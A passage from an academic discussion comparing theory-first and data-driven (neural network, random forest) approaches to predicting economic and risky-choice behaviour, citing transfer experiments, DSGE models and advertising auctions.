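Researchers disagree about how to use the gap between theories and flexible predictors. Some want to start with the most accurate predictor and build theory from what it gets right. Their best argument is that people who build theories by hand miss things. Oh and Gobet point to a network trained on about 13,000 risky-choice problems, which captured patterns that all 21 existing theories had missed. It also rediscovered the S-shaped utility curve of prospect theory, which had not been built in. On this view, models transfer poorly mainly because their training data are too narrow. When Andrews and colleagues trained on three groups instead of one, the random forest's disadvantage shrank, and a much wider range of experiments might remove it.

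Others want to start with a theory and use networks to fill its gaps. Theory connects situations that look different in the data and can be applied to rules that nobody has tried. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) makes this case for macroeconomics. An analyst can solve a structural model again under a new policy, whereas a network trained under the old policy has no data on the new behaviour. The theory can also generate artificial training data for conditions that have never occurred, which the paper finds more useful in practice than imposing fixed theoretical constraints on a network. Starting with theory also avoids the computational problem that Reichman and colleagues identified in turning an accurate predictor into a readable explanation.

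The transfer results support the theory-first position for new kinds of choice, but not for new people, since the random forest did as well as prospect theory when the lotteries stayed the same. More varied data could weaken theory's advantage even on new kinds of choice. More data from the old rules cannot help predict behaviour under new ones. *Economic World Model* (2026) trains networks to predict how households change their decisions when conditions change. This is a better target than the decisions themselves, but it only helps if past changes were similar enough to the new one.

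The advertising auctions also show the risk of relying on theory alone, because an equilibrium model would have missed the initial jump in prices. A combined model could use the auction's rules to calculate the most profitable bids and a network to learn how far real bids depart from them over time. Researchers could fit this model, a pure equilibrium model and an unrestricted network to data from the early switches, then compare how well each predicts prices after the later ones. That would test the two positions more directly than another comparison on held-out games.
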